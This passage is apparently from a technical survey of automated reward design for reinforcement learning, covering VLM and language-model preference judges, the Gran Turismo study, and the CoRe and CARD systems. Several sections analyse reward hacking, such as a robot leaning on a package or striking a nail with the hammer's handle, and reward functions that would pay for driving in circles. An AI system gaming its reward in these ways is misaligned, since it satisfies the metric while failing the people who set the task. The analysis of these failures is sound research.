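Another way to reduce fatigue was to ask for less precise answers. Tests showed that users got significantly less tired when they gave scores on a scale of five or seven levels instead of 100. The rougher scores noticeably slowed the search only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time a person would have stopped. Choosing between two videos requires an even less precise answer.

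In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a large population but showed the user only a small part of it, and asked for a favourite only once every few generations. This cut the number of evaluations tenfold compared with a standard interactive search. In a reward search, this would reduce how many candidates the user views, but it would reduce training only if the program could decide which candidates to leave out before training them.

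Some systems used a model to predict the user's judgement. In one that Takagi describes, the program estimated scores for 200 candidates from their similarity to candidates the user had already rated, then showed the user only the ten with the highest estimates. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, used predicted scores to design a microscopic machine part, and four simple rules were enough to predict the scores accurately. With such a predictor, the number of candidates can grow without a matching increase in human work.

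These predictors did not always help. Takagi reports that one performed well in simulation, but tests with people found no significant reduction in fatigue. A neural network meant to filter out unmusical melodies was also very hard to get right. One difficulty is that people's standards shift during a search, so a score from an early generation may not mean the same as a later one. Hazra and colleagues similarly argue for using comparisons in REvolve because people who scored each video would have to readjust their scale as the driving improved. A judgement that one drive is better than another stays valid when better drives appear, so old comparisons are more suitable than old scores for training a predictor.

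In one robot experiment in the survey, a model eventually took over all the evaluation from the user. The robot had to learn to avoid obstacles, and the user shone a light on its sensors whenever it behaved badly. The program used these signals to build a model of what the user wanted, then continued the search using the model to evaluate candidates. Extra candidates now required no human work, but the quality of every choice depended on whether the model was accurate for behaviour the user had never seen.

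## Gran Turismo: a vision-language model makes the comparisons

Sony AI trains racing agents for the video game Gran Turismo 7. In a November 2025 study, Ma and colleagues searched for reward functions for such an agent and used a vision-language model (VLM) to make every comparison. A VLM takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. A person only commented on the winner of each round, so the human work stayed the same however many reward functions the program tried.

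### AI labels in language-model training

Training language models takes so many comparisons that developers had already replaced some of the human ones with AI ones. One dataset for teaching models to summarise Reddit posts contains 92,000 choices between two summaries. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic introduced AI preference labels in *Constitutional AI*. A language model chose the less harmful of two answers by following a list of written principles, and a reward model learned from these choices and from human ones.

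That work did not compare AI labels with human labels on the same task. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one summarising model with human labels and another with labels from a language model. People shown summaries from both models preferred each model's summary about half the time.

The AI labels were also much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 per AI label and $0.67 per human label, at 2023 prices, so labelling all 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with the model and $62,000 with people. The $0.06 covers two calls to the model, because they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They did this because the model's answer partly depended on which summary came first. When they swapped the two summaries, the largest model they tested still picked the same position, and therefore the other summary, in 18% of cases, and the smallest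 did so in 56%.

The largest model matched the human choice 78% of the time, while people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of such pairs. But the test included only pairs on which the human labeller was confident, so it was probably easier than the full dataset.

Two short summaries fit easily into one prompt, but a race lasts many minutes, and a judge has to notice brief events such as a collision or a wheel leaving the track.

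### One round of the search

The user describes the task in words. In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues used a deliberately vague description: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round then has six steps.

1. A language model (GPT-4o) writes ten reward functions, each first as a plan in English and then as Python code. If the code fails on random inputs, the model gets the error message and tries again.
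2. A filter checks the ten reward functions against comparisons from earlier rounds and keeps the five that agree with them best.
3. The program trains an agent on each of the five.
4. A VLM (GPT-4.1) compares all ten pairs of agents.
5. The program ranks the agents from the ten answers and picks the winner.
6. A person watches the winner and writes a comment. The next prompt contains this comment, the winner's code and a record of how each component of its reward changed during training.

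The search runs for four rounds and returns the reward function that won the last round. For the final evaluation, Ma and colleagues train three new agents on that function, five times as long as they trained agents during the search.

Unlike Eureka, the system does not show the language model the simulator's source code, because Ma and colleagues think few complex simulators would fit into a prompt. The model gets only an annotated list of the variables it can use. They acknowledge that naming and annotating these variables took some effort, so a user with a new simulator would have to do this work first.

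The shorter training saves a lot of computing time, but the VLM then judges agents that are still learning. Ma and colleagues say these agents are usually good enough to compare. They did not test whether the best of five partly trained agents would still be the best after full training.

The VLM also never compares agents from different rounds, so the search returns the fourth round's winner even if an earlier winner drove better. Comparing the four winners at the end would take only three more comparisons, and ICPL includes a final choice of this kind.

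### From three minutes of driving to a verdict

The agents take between 10 and 30 minutes to complete four laps. Ma and colleagues use only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter, and cut this into 15-second clips. Each agent therefore has at most twelve clips.

To compare two agents, the VLM first receives the opening clip of each, made up of ten video frames per second and the game's own data about the race for each frame. It describes what both agents do and how they differ, in enough detail for a reader who has not seen the video. It repeats this for each subsequent pair of clips. A language model then takes all the descriptions and must choose one agent as better, without the option of a tie, and briefly explain the choice.

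A comparison therefore takes up to 12 + 1 = 13 calls to a model. With ten pairs per round and four rounds, the comparisons in one search take up to

13 × 10 × 4 = 520 calls

Each call to compare two clips includes 300 video frames, which adds up to 144,000 over the whole search. Writing the reward functions takes only about 80 calls, plus any repairs. Ma and colleagues do not report the cost of a comparison, but it must take far more computation than one of Lee and colleagues' six-cent labels.

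Training ten agents per round instead of five would raise the number of pairs from 10 to 45 and the calls from 130 to 585. If the VLM described each agent's clips once and the program reused the descriptions, five agents would require 60 descriptions and 10 verdicts, or 70 calls instead of 130. However, Ma and colleagues found it important to show the VLM two clips side by side, because its descriptions contain mistakes and the difference between two agents matters more than an exact account of either.

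The first lap is a sensible place to judge sportsmanship, since the agent starts last and has to pass other cars. But it is at most about a quarter of the driving, so an agent that is supposed to win races is judged without regard to where it finishes.

### Ranking five agents with the Bradley-Terry model

The program turns the ten answers into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips. With a positive strength s for each agent in place of exp(r), the formula is

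P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The program looks for the strengths that make the actual answers most likely. With these strengths, each agent's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose agent A wins three of its four comparisons, B, C and D win two each, and E wins one. The best-fitting strengths are then about 2.49 for A, 1 for B, C and D, and 0.40 for E. These give A a 71% chance of beating each of B, C and D and an 86% chance of beating E. The four probabilities add up to three, the number of comparisons A won.

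In this search, however, the Bradley-Terry model doesn't affect which agent wins. When every agent meets every other agent exactly once, ranking by strength gives the same order as counting wins, including ties. The model is useful when agents have faced different opponents, as with REvolve's Elo ratings. A larger version of the Gran Turismo search could compare only some of the pairs and use the model to rank the agents.

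### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The program also stores every answer with the two recordings it refers to. In the next round, it uses these to screen the new reward functions before training any agents on them. For each stored pair, it computes the average reward per step that the new function would have given to each recording. If the recording that the VLM preferred gets the higher average, the reward function agrees with that comparison. The score of the reward function is its trajectory alignment coefficient:

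coefficient = 2 × (share of stored comparisons it agrees with) − 1

A reward function that agrees with 24 of 30 comparisons scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The score is 1 for complete agreement, −1 for complete disagreement, and about 0 for a function that returns random numbers. Computing the score takes almost no time compared with training an agent.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the coefficient as a way for engineers to check a reward function against an expert's preferences. They illustrate it with a reward function that gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes nine trips in ten safely and crashes on the tenth averages

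0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points

so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The four kinds of driving (always safe, usually safe, parked and crashing) form six pairs, and the reward function gets the other five right. Its coefficient is therefore 2 × 5/6 − 1, or about 0.67.

Their full formula, which statisticians know as Kendall's tau-b, also allows for ties:

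(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. Without ties, the formula reduces to the simpler version that Ma and colleagues use.

The coefficient helped people choose between reward functions in a study by Muslimani and colleagues. The 11 participants, who all had experience of reinforcement learning, compared pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. An expert's ranking of 12 recordings gave nearly the same coefficients as a ranking of 1,200.

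### Why the filter had too few comparisons

The Gran Turismo filter probably did little because it had few stored comparisons to use. It had none in the first round, so its choice of five reward functions was arbitrary. It had 10 in the second round, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth.

To find out how many comparisons the coefficient needs, Ma and colleagues pooled all 400 comparisons from ten searches and computed coefficients from random samples of different sizes. They then checked whether the reward function with the higher coefficient had also produced the agent that the VLM preferred. This was true clearly more often than chance only when the sample had about 100 comparisons or more. At ten comparisons per round, a search would need ten rounds to collect that many.

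Even 100 may be too few. The test included the comparisons in each sample, so a sample of 100 contained a quarter of the answers. The sample also came from ten separate searches, which probably produced more varied driving than a single search would.

A ranking of 12 recordings contains 66 pairs, so the coefficient needed fewer comparisons in the food-and-water task. One likely reason is that Muslimani and colleagues deliberately chose recordings with very different behaviour, in a much simpler world. Another is that the Gran Turismo reward functions were very similar. All 200 that Ma and colleagues trained agents on rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving. After they adjusted the weights of the components, nearly all the reward functions gave almost the same rewards as the best one. Reward functions that differ mainly in their weights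 will rank most clear cases the same way, so the filter needs many close cases to separate them.

### How often the VLM agreed with people

Ma and colleagues tested the VLM's judgement on ten randomly chosen rounds, each with five agents and ten pairs. Ten people who knew the game compared 20 to 30 pairs each, without knowing the VLM's choices. Every pair had at least two judges.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with a person. The last column estimates how often each judge was right, assuming as before that every pair is equally hard and that mistakes are independent.

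| Judge | What it was given | Agreement with people | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Video | 78.5% | 88% |
| VLM | Video and race data | 74.1% | 82% |
| VLM | Race data only | 71.5% | 78% |
| VLM | Video only | 63.0% | 67% |

With both kinds of input, the VLM agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. The study collected only 200 to 300 human judgements, so a difference of four or five points could be due to chance. The VLM could in principle exceed the 78.5% that Ma and colleagues describe as its upper bound. People make mistakes, so on the same assumptions a judge that was always right would agree with them 88% of the time.

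The VLM got most of its information from the race data rather than the video. Its agreement fell by eleven points without the data but by less than three without the video, and the smaller drop may be chance. People judged from video alone and did much better than the VLM did with only video. The 74.1% is therefore good evidence that a model can judge driving in a simulator that records everything, but little evidence that it can judge a robot from video alone. GPT-4.1 came out in early 2025, and newer models may be better at judging video.

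A judge with 82% accuracy still often misses the best agent. If it compares all ten pairs among five agents and the program breaks ties at random, the best agent wins about 63% of the time. At a person's accuracy of 88%, the best agent would win about 73% of the time. A random choice would find it 20% of the time. Some of the VLM's misses are harmless, because the second-best agent may be nearly as good.

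### Results against GT Sophy

The most demanding comparison was with GT Sophy, a Sony AI agent that races better than the best human players. Experts in reinforcement learning and game design had refined its reward function over a long time. All experiments used one track, Lake Maggiore, and one car, a Mercedes-AMG GT3.

Ma and colleagues ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. The first was the full version. The second wrote and trained a single reward function per round, with a human comment on it, which is essentially the Text2Reward method. The third was the full version, but with the human comment replaced by a language model's description of the winner.

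In the test races, the agent started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers and had four laps to catch up. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars, and no more time off the track, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Ma and colleagues moved agents that broke either limit to last place.

| | Full version | Text2Reward version | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
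| Searches with a valid agent | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Searches that beat GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance behind the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy's average distance was 318 m. A human player with more than 25 years of experience in the series averaged 549 m.

A search with very little human work can therefore match a reward function that took experts a long time to develop. Only three of the ten searches did so, and a user who runs one search would more often get an agent that drives cleanly but finishes behind GT Sophy. Someone who runs ten has to find out which went best. Ma and colleagues could do this with a fitness metric made up of finishing places and the two limits, but they could set those limits only because GT Sophy already existed.

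Comparing the full version with the Text2Reward version gives a rough idea of how much the VLM's choices contributed, because picking one of five reward functions at random is no better than writing only one. The full version did better on every measure, and Ma and colleagues conclude that searching over several reward functions made the results better and more consistent. The counts alone are weak evidence, though, because if the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as 10 against 8 would appear in about half of such experiments, and so would a gap as large as 3 against 1.

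The human comments had a much clearer effect. Without them, the number of searches with a valid agent fell from ten to three, and a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

### What the human comments added

The VLM replaced people in choosing among the agents, but people still wrote the comments. A round with 50 agents would still need only one comment, whereas REvolve's evaluators would have to watch all 50. The last of the four comments can't affect the result, because the search ends after the fourth round.

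Without human comments, the agents tended to exceed the limits on collisions and on time off the track, and their performance became less reliable from round to round. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "human grounding". Restrictions on the language model's comments might also explain some of the gap. The language model was prompted to summarise the agent's behaviour objectively, without judging whether it was good or bad. A person could write that the agent was hitting other cars too often, but the language model's comments could only describe the collisions. Its summary also covered at most the first three minutes of driving.

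The experiment shows that a neutral summary is a poor replacement for human comments, but a language model might still be able to write useful ones. A fairer test would let it criticise the agent and suggest what to fix.

One of the researchers wrote the comments. Someone who knows how reward functions work can describe a problem in a way that is easier to turn into code, so an ordinary player's comments might have helped less.

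Ma and colleagues also used the system for two driving styles that nobody had tried to train in Gran Turismo 7, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each. These styles are more typical of the tasks such a system is meant for, since no expert had written a reward function for them. But each style had only one search and no measurements, so the results show only that the system can work outside ordinary racing.

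### Later systems that automate the comments

Two systems from 2026 have an AI model write the criticism as well. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) divide an instruction into smaller steps and have GPT-5 watch each agent, score it between 0 and 1 on every step, and explain each score. The program keeps the agent with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses its explanations to revise the reward function. Because GPT-5 scores agents one at a time, the number of judgements grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

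In one example, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands but leaned against the package instead. The package still reached its destination, so a check of its final position would have counted as a success. GPT-5 scored the hand-contact step 0.5 and described the contact as weak. It then changed the reward function so that moving the package earned reward only while both hands touched it. Over five rounds, the instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while a version of Eureka reached 0.28.

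On four humanoid tasks, this system averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, gave the instruction-following scores, so these results don't establish that people would prefer the system's behaviour. A smaller test is more convincing because it also used the benchmark's own check of success. In that test, adding GPT-5's analysis of the recordings to Eureka raised the success rate from 55% to 83%, which suggests that AI comments can help when the model is free to say what went wrong.

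In the same study, raising the number of reward functions per round from one to eight increased the success rate from 20% to 100%. The wider search required no extra human work, as Ma and colleagues had hoped.

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) did ask people about the results. Their system uses a VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to describe what is wrong with each agent's movement, and keeps a record of every earlier attempt so that the search can return to a promising one. People compared its agents with those from five other methods on three tasks, such as making a four-legged robot canter. They preferred the new system's agents in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task, though 51% is practically a tie.

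Sadikoglu and colleagues also found a case where AI judges were badly wrong. A panel of three VLMs gave one robot's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, but the robot scored 0% on a measure that combines staying upright, keeping the right speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. Gran Turismo's race data may have helped Ma and colleagues' judge avoid some errors of this kind.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

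A follow-up from Sony AI uses the trajectory alignment coefficient to adjust reward functions instead of discarding them. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) first asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the target 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and 20% if they had not. Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers automated the tuning.

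The coefficient is hard to optimise directly because it only counts agreements. A small change to a weight usually leaves the count the same, which gives a training algorithm no indication of which way to go. Muslimani and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth version, the average over all comparisons of

y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two recordings, and y is 1 if the judge preferred the first and −1 if it preferred the second. tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper, so the average approaches the original coefficient. Each comparison contributes a value between −1 and 1. A mistaken answer that the reward function strongly contradicts therefore has little effect on the weights, whereas in the usual way of training reward models it keeps pulling the weights in the wrong direction.

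The test in Gran Turismo 7 used 1,429 comparisons, in which the faster of two laps always won. The algorithm adjusted only the weight for progress along the track, raising it from its usual 1.0 to 7.0. Agents trained with the new weight averaged 270.7 seconds per lap across 552 cars, compared with 276.0 seconds before. With another 118 comparisons, the algorithm adjusted the weights for overtaking and collisions to produce an aggressive driver and a timid one. Formulas and measured behaviour decided all of these comparisons, so the racing results do not show how well the method handles mistakes made by people or vision-language models.

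This approach suits the reward functions in Ma and colleagues' search, which differed mostly in their weights. The researchers had tried something similar on two unsuccessful reward functions, adjusting the weights to match the rewards of their best function as closely as possible. New agents trained on the first adjusted function did better. Those trained on the second finished in better positions but collided more often, even though its rewards matched the best function's almost perfectly.

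## CoRe and CARD: scoring new candidates on comparisons already made

In the Gran Turismo search, Ma and colleagues used stored comparisons only as a filter, and still trained and compared an agent for every reward function that passed. CoRe and CARD rely on stored comparisons more heavily. CoRe uses them to choose between candidates, and CARD uses them to decide whether a candidate is worth training. Both score a new reward function on existing recordings, so scoring it requires no new labels or training runs.

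### Ten comparisons and three reward functions

Suppose a program has stored five recordings of a car on the 1,000-metre trip, and a judge has compared all ten pairs. The judge likes the careful drive best, then a drive that arrives but tailgates for 40 seconds, then the parked car, then a crash after 800 metres, and finally a crash after 300.

A language model now writes three reward functions. All of them give 1 point per metre of progress. A subtracts 100 for a collision and B subtracts 1,000. C also subtracts 1,000, and takes off 5 points for every second of following too closely. The program adds up what each function would have paid for each recording:

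| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Follows too closely | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash after 800 m | 700 | −200 | −200 |
| Crash after 300 m | 200 | −700 | −700 |
| Pairs ranked as the judge did | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A ranks both crashes above the parked car and ties the two drives that arrive. B has only the second error, the tie, and C has neither, so the program picks C. It could score a thousand more reward functions the same way without any new comparisons from the judge.

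A larger search still needs a larger store, because with enough candidates some will match the judge by luck. A reward function that ranked pairs by coin flip would match ten independent answers about once in 1,024 tries. But the store can grow slowly. Suppose we want to estimate the agreement rates of K candidates, and want all K estimates to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, it is enough to have

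ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

independent comparisons. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 254 for four candidates, 530 for a thousand and 876 for a million. Fresh comparisons grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates, so for large searches the difference is enormous.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are a random sample and that the candidates were written without reference to them. Neither assumption holds exactly in a real search. Ten pairs made from five recordings share recordings, so they aren't independent, and a language model that keeps revising the winning candidate will gradually fit its code to the stored answers. The formula also covers only how well a candidate agrees with the judge on recordings like the stored ones, not whether it would train a good policy.

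### How CoRe chooses a reward function

In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) use this kind of score to train robots that handle objects. Their system adds two rewards together at every step. The first is ordinary code, written by a small language model (GPT-4.1 mini) that is given a description of the available variables but not the simulator's source code. The second is a neural network that takes an image of the scene as input and is meant to capture what the code misses. Each can contribute between −0.5 and 0.5.

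Only one policy is trained throughout. On most tasks, the program pauses every 4,000 steps, draws 20 random pairs of short clips from the robot's experience, and asks a VLM (Gemini 2.0 Flash) which clip in each pair is better. Every 25,000 steps, the language model writes four new versions of the code. The program keeps the version that agrees with the largest share of the stored answers, recalculates the rewards for all past experience, and continues training the same policy. The five searches produce 20 candidates in total.

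The store therefore grows, reaching 500 comparisons, and its clips come from a policy that is improving, so later candidates are scored on more relevant comparisons than earlier candidates are. The first search happens before training and selects by task completion, as Eureka does, instead of using the selection rule. Task scores also appear in the feedback to the language model. CoRe relies on a task metric less than Eureka does, but it can't be run as described without one.

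Ni and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to hammer in a nail to explain why they want to stop selecting by task completion. The language model's code has one term for handling the hammer and one for the position of the nail. A candidate that puts most of its weight on the nail term gets the highest task completion, because the check measures the nail's position. But the robot can then learn to hit the nail with the handle. A judge who compares videos could mark this down, and the program would then favour code that gives more weight to handling the hammer. Lee and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when a humanoid moved a package by leaning on it.

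This is a good argument for using preferences, but it's unclear whether CoRe's judge supplies the right ones. The prompt includes an image of the finished task and an instruction to prefer the clip whose last frame is closer to that image. It describes the task as hammering the nail "completely in with a red hammer" and doesn't mention the head or the handle. The judge might still detect a hammer held the wrong way round, if the picture shows it, but the instructions mostly call for another estimate of task completion.

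### The learned second reward

The VLM also gives each frame a progress score between 0 and 1. In one example clip, a cube moves towards a hole and drops in, and the three frames score 0.3, 0.6 and 1. In the other clip, the cube does not move, and all three frames score 0.3.

A preference for one clip doesn't show which moment made it better, so a reward model needs many comparisons to learn this. The progress scores help with this problem. Ni and colleagues train their network to predict the VLM's choices, as Christiano and colleagues did with human choices, and add a penalty when the network's rewards are spread over the frames very differently from the progress scores. With the learned reward alone, the average success rate on seven tasks was 59% when training used the progress scores and 42% when it didn't.

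### CoRe's results

Ni and colleagues tested CoRe on ten simulated tasks, with three training runs each. Seven tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg, involve rigid objects and are scored by success rate. The other three involve cloth, rope and water, and each has its own score, where higher is better. The table includes versions of CoRe with only one of its two rewards.

| | Seven rigid-object tasks, average | Folding cloth | Straightening rope | Carrying water |
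|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own detailed reward | 99.3% | −0.08 | 18.1 | −18.3 |
| CoRe | 99.0% | −0.10 | 20.6 | −30.0 |
| Eureka | 75.5% | −0.19 | 16.2 | −38.8 |
| Code only, first search | 53.2% | −0.68 | 15.8 | −88.1 |
| Code only, after four selections by agreement | 83.4% | −0.32 | 18.6 | −35.8 |
| Learned reward only | 59.0% | −0.14 | 19.0 | −33.2 |

CoRe nearly matched the benchmark's own reward on the rigid objects and scored highest among the automated methods on cloth, rope and water. It needed both its code and its learned reward. For pressing a button, the code alone reached 59% and the learned reward alone 9%, but together they reached 100%.

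On the hammer task, CoRe succeeded 98% of the time. Agents trained on a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise succeeded in 61% of attempts, which Ni and colleagues attribute to striking with the handle instead of the head. If they are right, the benchmark counts handle strikes as successes, and CoRe's 98% could include some. Finding out how many would require watching the videos.

For five tasks, Ni and colleagues rebuilt the simulation to match a real set-up, retrained the policies and ran them on a real robot arm without further training. Each method had 20 attempts per task. CoRe opened the drawer in 90% of attempts, against 80% for the best of the other methods, turned the dial in 70%, against 45%, and drove in the nail in 80%, against 35%. The drawer result differs by only two successes, and the nail result by nine. CoRe also pulled the rope to 84% of its full length, against 73% for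 the next best method, and folded the cloth with an error of 3.2 cm, against 4.5 cm.

### How much the selection rule contributed

The success of the whole system is weak evidence for choosing by agreement, since the learned reward could account for most of it. The version with only the code is more informative. Its success rate rose from 53% after the first search to 83% after four selections by agreement. Ni and colleagues attribute this rise to the selection rule, but every selection also came with four new candidates and fresh feedback from training. A search that picked one of the four at random might have improved too, but they did not test this.

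Eureka is the better comparison because it used the same language model and the same number of candidates but selected by task completion. CoRe's code-only version did better than Eureka on six of the ten tasks, worse on two and equally well on two. With three runs per task, this suggests that choosing by agreement is at least as good as choosing by completion, and possibly better. However, the methods also differed in that Eureka's language model could read the simulator's code and CoRe kept training one policy as the reward changed.

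Using a much stronger language model hardly helped. When GPT-5.4 wrote the code for the hammer task, the code-only version went from 54.0% to 54.7%, at nine times the cost.

### Counting CoRe's labels

CoRe used 500 labels for each rigid-object task, 150 for the cloth task, and 200 each for the rope and water tasks. Three methods that also learn rewards from a VLM's judgements used between 500 and 21,000 labels. Ni and colleagues report that CoRe needed 3 to 40 times fewer labels.

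CoRe's saving is smaller if we count images instead of labels. Each CoRe label covers eight images (two clips of three frames each, plus a picture of the start and one of the goal), whereas a method called RL-VLM-F compares two single images. On the rigid objects, RL-VLM-F used ten times as many labels as CoRe but only 2.5 times as many images. On the cloth, CoRe used more images than RL-VLM-F.

A full CoRe run cost $0.37 in model calls and took 2.15 hours on average. Eureka, which trains a policy for each candidate, took 1.87 hours, so CoRe saved no time in this experiment by avoiding that training. Training a single policy with a fixed reward took about an hour, so full training runs for Eureka's 20 candidates, one after another, would have taken about 20 hours. The candidates must have trained only briefly or in parallel.

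The VLM picked the clip with more task completion in 51.5% of pairs and the wrong one in 15%, and gave no preference in the rest. When it did choose, it was right about 77% of the time, so a reward function that ranked every pair correctly would match only about 77% of its answers. Random errors shrink the differences between candidates' scores, but more labels can compensate. Systematic errors do more harm with a stored set than with fresh comparisons, because the same wrong answers affect every later selection.

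### CARD: testing a reward function before training on it

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that uses stored recordings to avoid wasted training runs. Like Text2Reward, CARD works on one reward function at a time, but it does so without a person.

The language model writes a reward function, and the program trains a policy on it and records 100 attempts. CARD assumes that every successful attempt is better than every failed one, so no judge has to compare them. If 60 attempts succeeded and 40 failed, this would give 60 × 40 = 2,400 comparisons.

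The language model then revises the code. Before training on the new version, the program uses it to calculate the average reward per step for each stored recording. Ideally, every success would score higher than every failure, but the reward function passes if the success scores higher in at least about 80% of the comparisons. If it passes, the program trains a new policy and adds its recordings to the store. Otherwise, it skips training and shows the language model a success and a failure that the code ranked in the wrong order.

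This is only possible when the simulator can recognise success, so CARD still needs a metric. A nail driven in with the hammer's handle would count as a success, and every comparison would favour it over a failed attempt that used the hammer properly. The store must also contain both successes and failures, so no comparisons can be made if the first policy never succeeds.

*PROF* (2025) offers another way to get comparisons without human labelling, for settings where a program has recordings but no simulator to train in. It scores reward code by how often the code gives an expert's recordings more reward than ordinary recordings, and more than copies of the expert's recordings with random noise added. This requires a few expert demonstrations, which may be hard to get for a task that nobody has done before.

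### How many training runs CARD saves

By default, CARD writes a first reward function and revises it twice. The first version always needs training because there are no recordings yet, and the last needs training to produce the final policy, so the test can skip at most one training run in three, the middle one. Each run took between half an hour and about four hours, depending on the task. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the test prevented a run.

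CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task and Eureka about 663,000, mostly because CARD writes three reward functions instead of dozens. CARD still matched or beat Eureka on all 12 robot-arm tasks that Sun and colleagues tried, and it roughly matched or beat expert-written rewards on ten of them. It did worse without the preference feedback on the three tasks where they tested this.

In a longer example with three revisions, the robot had to lift a cube, and the test rejected two reward functions in a row. The first policy had learned to grasp the cube without lifting it. Under the revised code, a successful recording averaged −1.64 points per step and a failed one −0.17, so the program skipped training. The language model then halved the penalties for distance and for large movements, and raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10. The successful recording now averaged −0.82 and the failed one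 −0.08, so the test rejected this version too.

These numbers show a problem with the stored recording. The total for the success went from −170.08 to −85.04, exactly half to every decimal place in the log. Halving the two penalties explains the whole change, so the terms for grasping and lifting must have contributed nothing, even though one of them now had five times the weight. A robot that really lifted the cube would have received some reward for it, so either the recording or its success label was probably wrong. The language model incorrectly wrote that the robot received the lifting reward in its last steps. A faulty comparison like this can cause good reward functions to be rejected while it stays in the store.

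The default search would also have ended with the reward function that failed the second time, because CARD never tests its last revision.

### Using stored comparisons to tune the code

Stored comparisons can also be used to tune a reward function's weights and other constants, as in Sony AI's later Gran Turismo work. *R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) separates this tuning from the choice of terms. A language model chooses the terms by evolving the code, much as in REvolve. It also writes several small programs that each judge which of two clips is better. These programs vote, and the clips with high-confidence labels are used to tune the constants.

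Li and colleagues report that their reward functions are better than those of strong earlier methods and human designers. The judges that produce the labels are code written by a language model, so labelling requires neither a person nor a VLM. But if the language model gets the task wrong, several of its judges may make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not reveal it.

### Where agreement on stored pairs misleads

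A fourth reward function for the car, D, is the same as C except that it rewards every metre driven instead of every metre of progress towards the destination. In the five stored recordings, each car either drives towards the destination or stands still, so C and D give identical totals and both match all ten answers. But a car trained on D can get a higher total by driving in circles than by arriving. More judgements about these five recordings would not distinguish C from D, because none of them shows a car driving in circles.

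Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, showed this with the trajectory alignment coefficient. In a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, they took five recordings from a trained agent and five from a half-trained one, and scored several reward functions on whether they rated the trained agent's recordings higher. The true reward got the maximum score of 1.0, but so did a reward with a large bonus for visiting an irrelevant square, which would draw an agent away from the door. The result was the same for a simulated running robot, with 50 recordings of each kind and a bonus for keeping its body at a certain height. Only a constant or random reward got a low score.

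They propose a stricter test, which builds a series of policies that gradually improve from the worse agent to the better one and checks whether the reward function ranks the whole series correctly. In the grid world, the true reward scored 0.98 and the distracting one 0.48. The test assumes that the preferred recordings come from an expert, and it requires running the policies in the simulator. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score is reliable only for behaviour that the stored recordings cover.

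Which recordings are stored therefore matters as well as how many. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) collects preferences between imagined rollouts instead of real ones. The method did substantially worse when it built these rollouts from everything the agent observes than when it used only features a language model had chosen for the reward.

CARD's test also differs from training because it compares average reward per step, whereas training maximises the total. Averaging is sensible because successful attempts end early and have less time to collect points. But it can pass a reward function that rewards failure more in total. Suppose a success takes 50 steps at 1 point each, and a failure lasts 200 steps at half a point each. The reward function passes because the success has the higher average, but training would favour a robot that never finishes,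 since the failure earns 100 points in total and the success only 50.

Agreement also doesn't reflect how a policy learns. A reward of 1 for a safe arrival and 0 otherwise never ranks a failure above a success, but it is a poor training signal. A reward function's score on stored recordings stays the same when the training procedure changes, whereas the rankings in Booth and colleagues' grid world did not.

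Ties are also a problem when few comparisons are stored. If four candidates each have an independent 90% chance of matching any stored answer, two or more share the top score 59% of the time with ten comparisons and 17% of the time with 100. Ties are more common when the candidates are as similar as those in the Gran Turismo search, where the filter needed about 100 comparisons.

### When to ask for fresh comparisons

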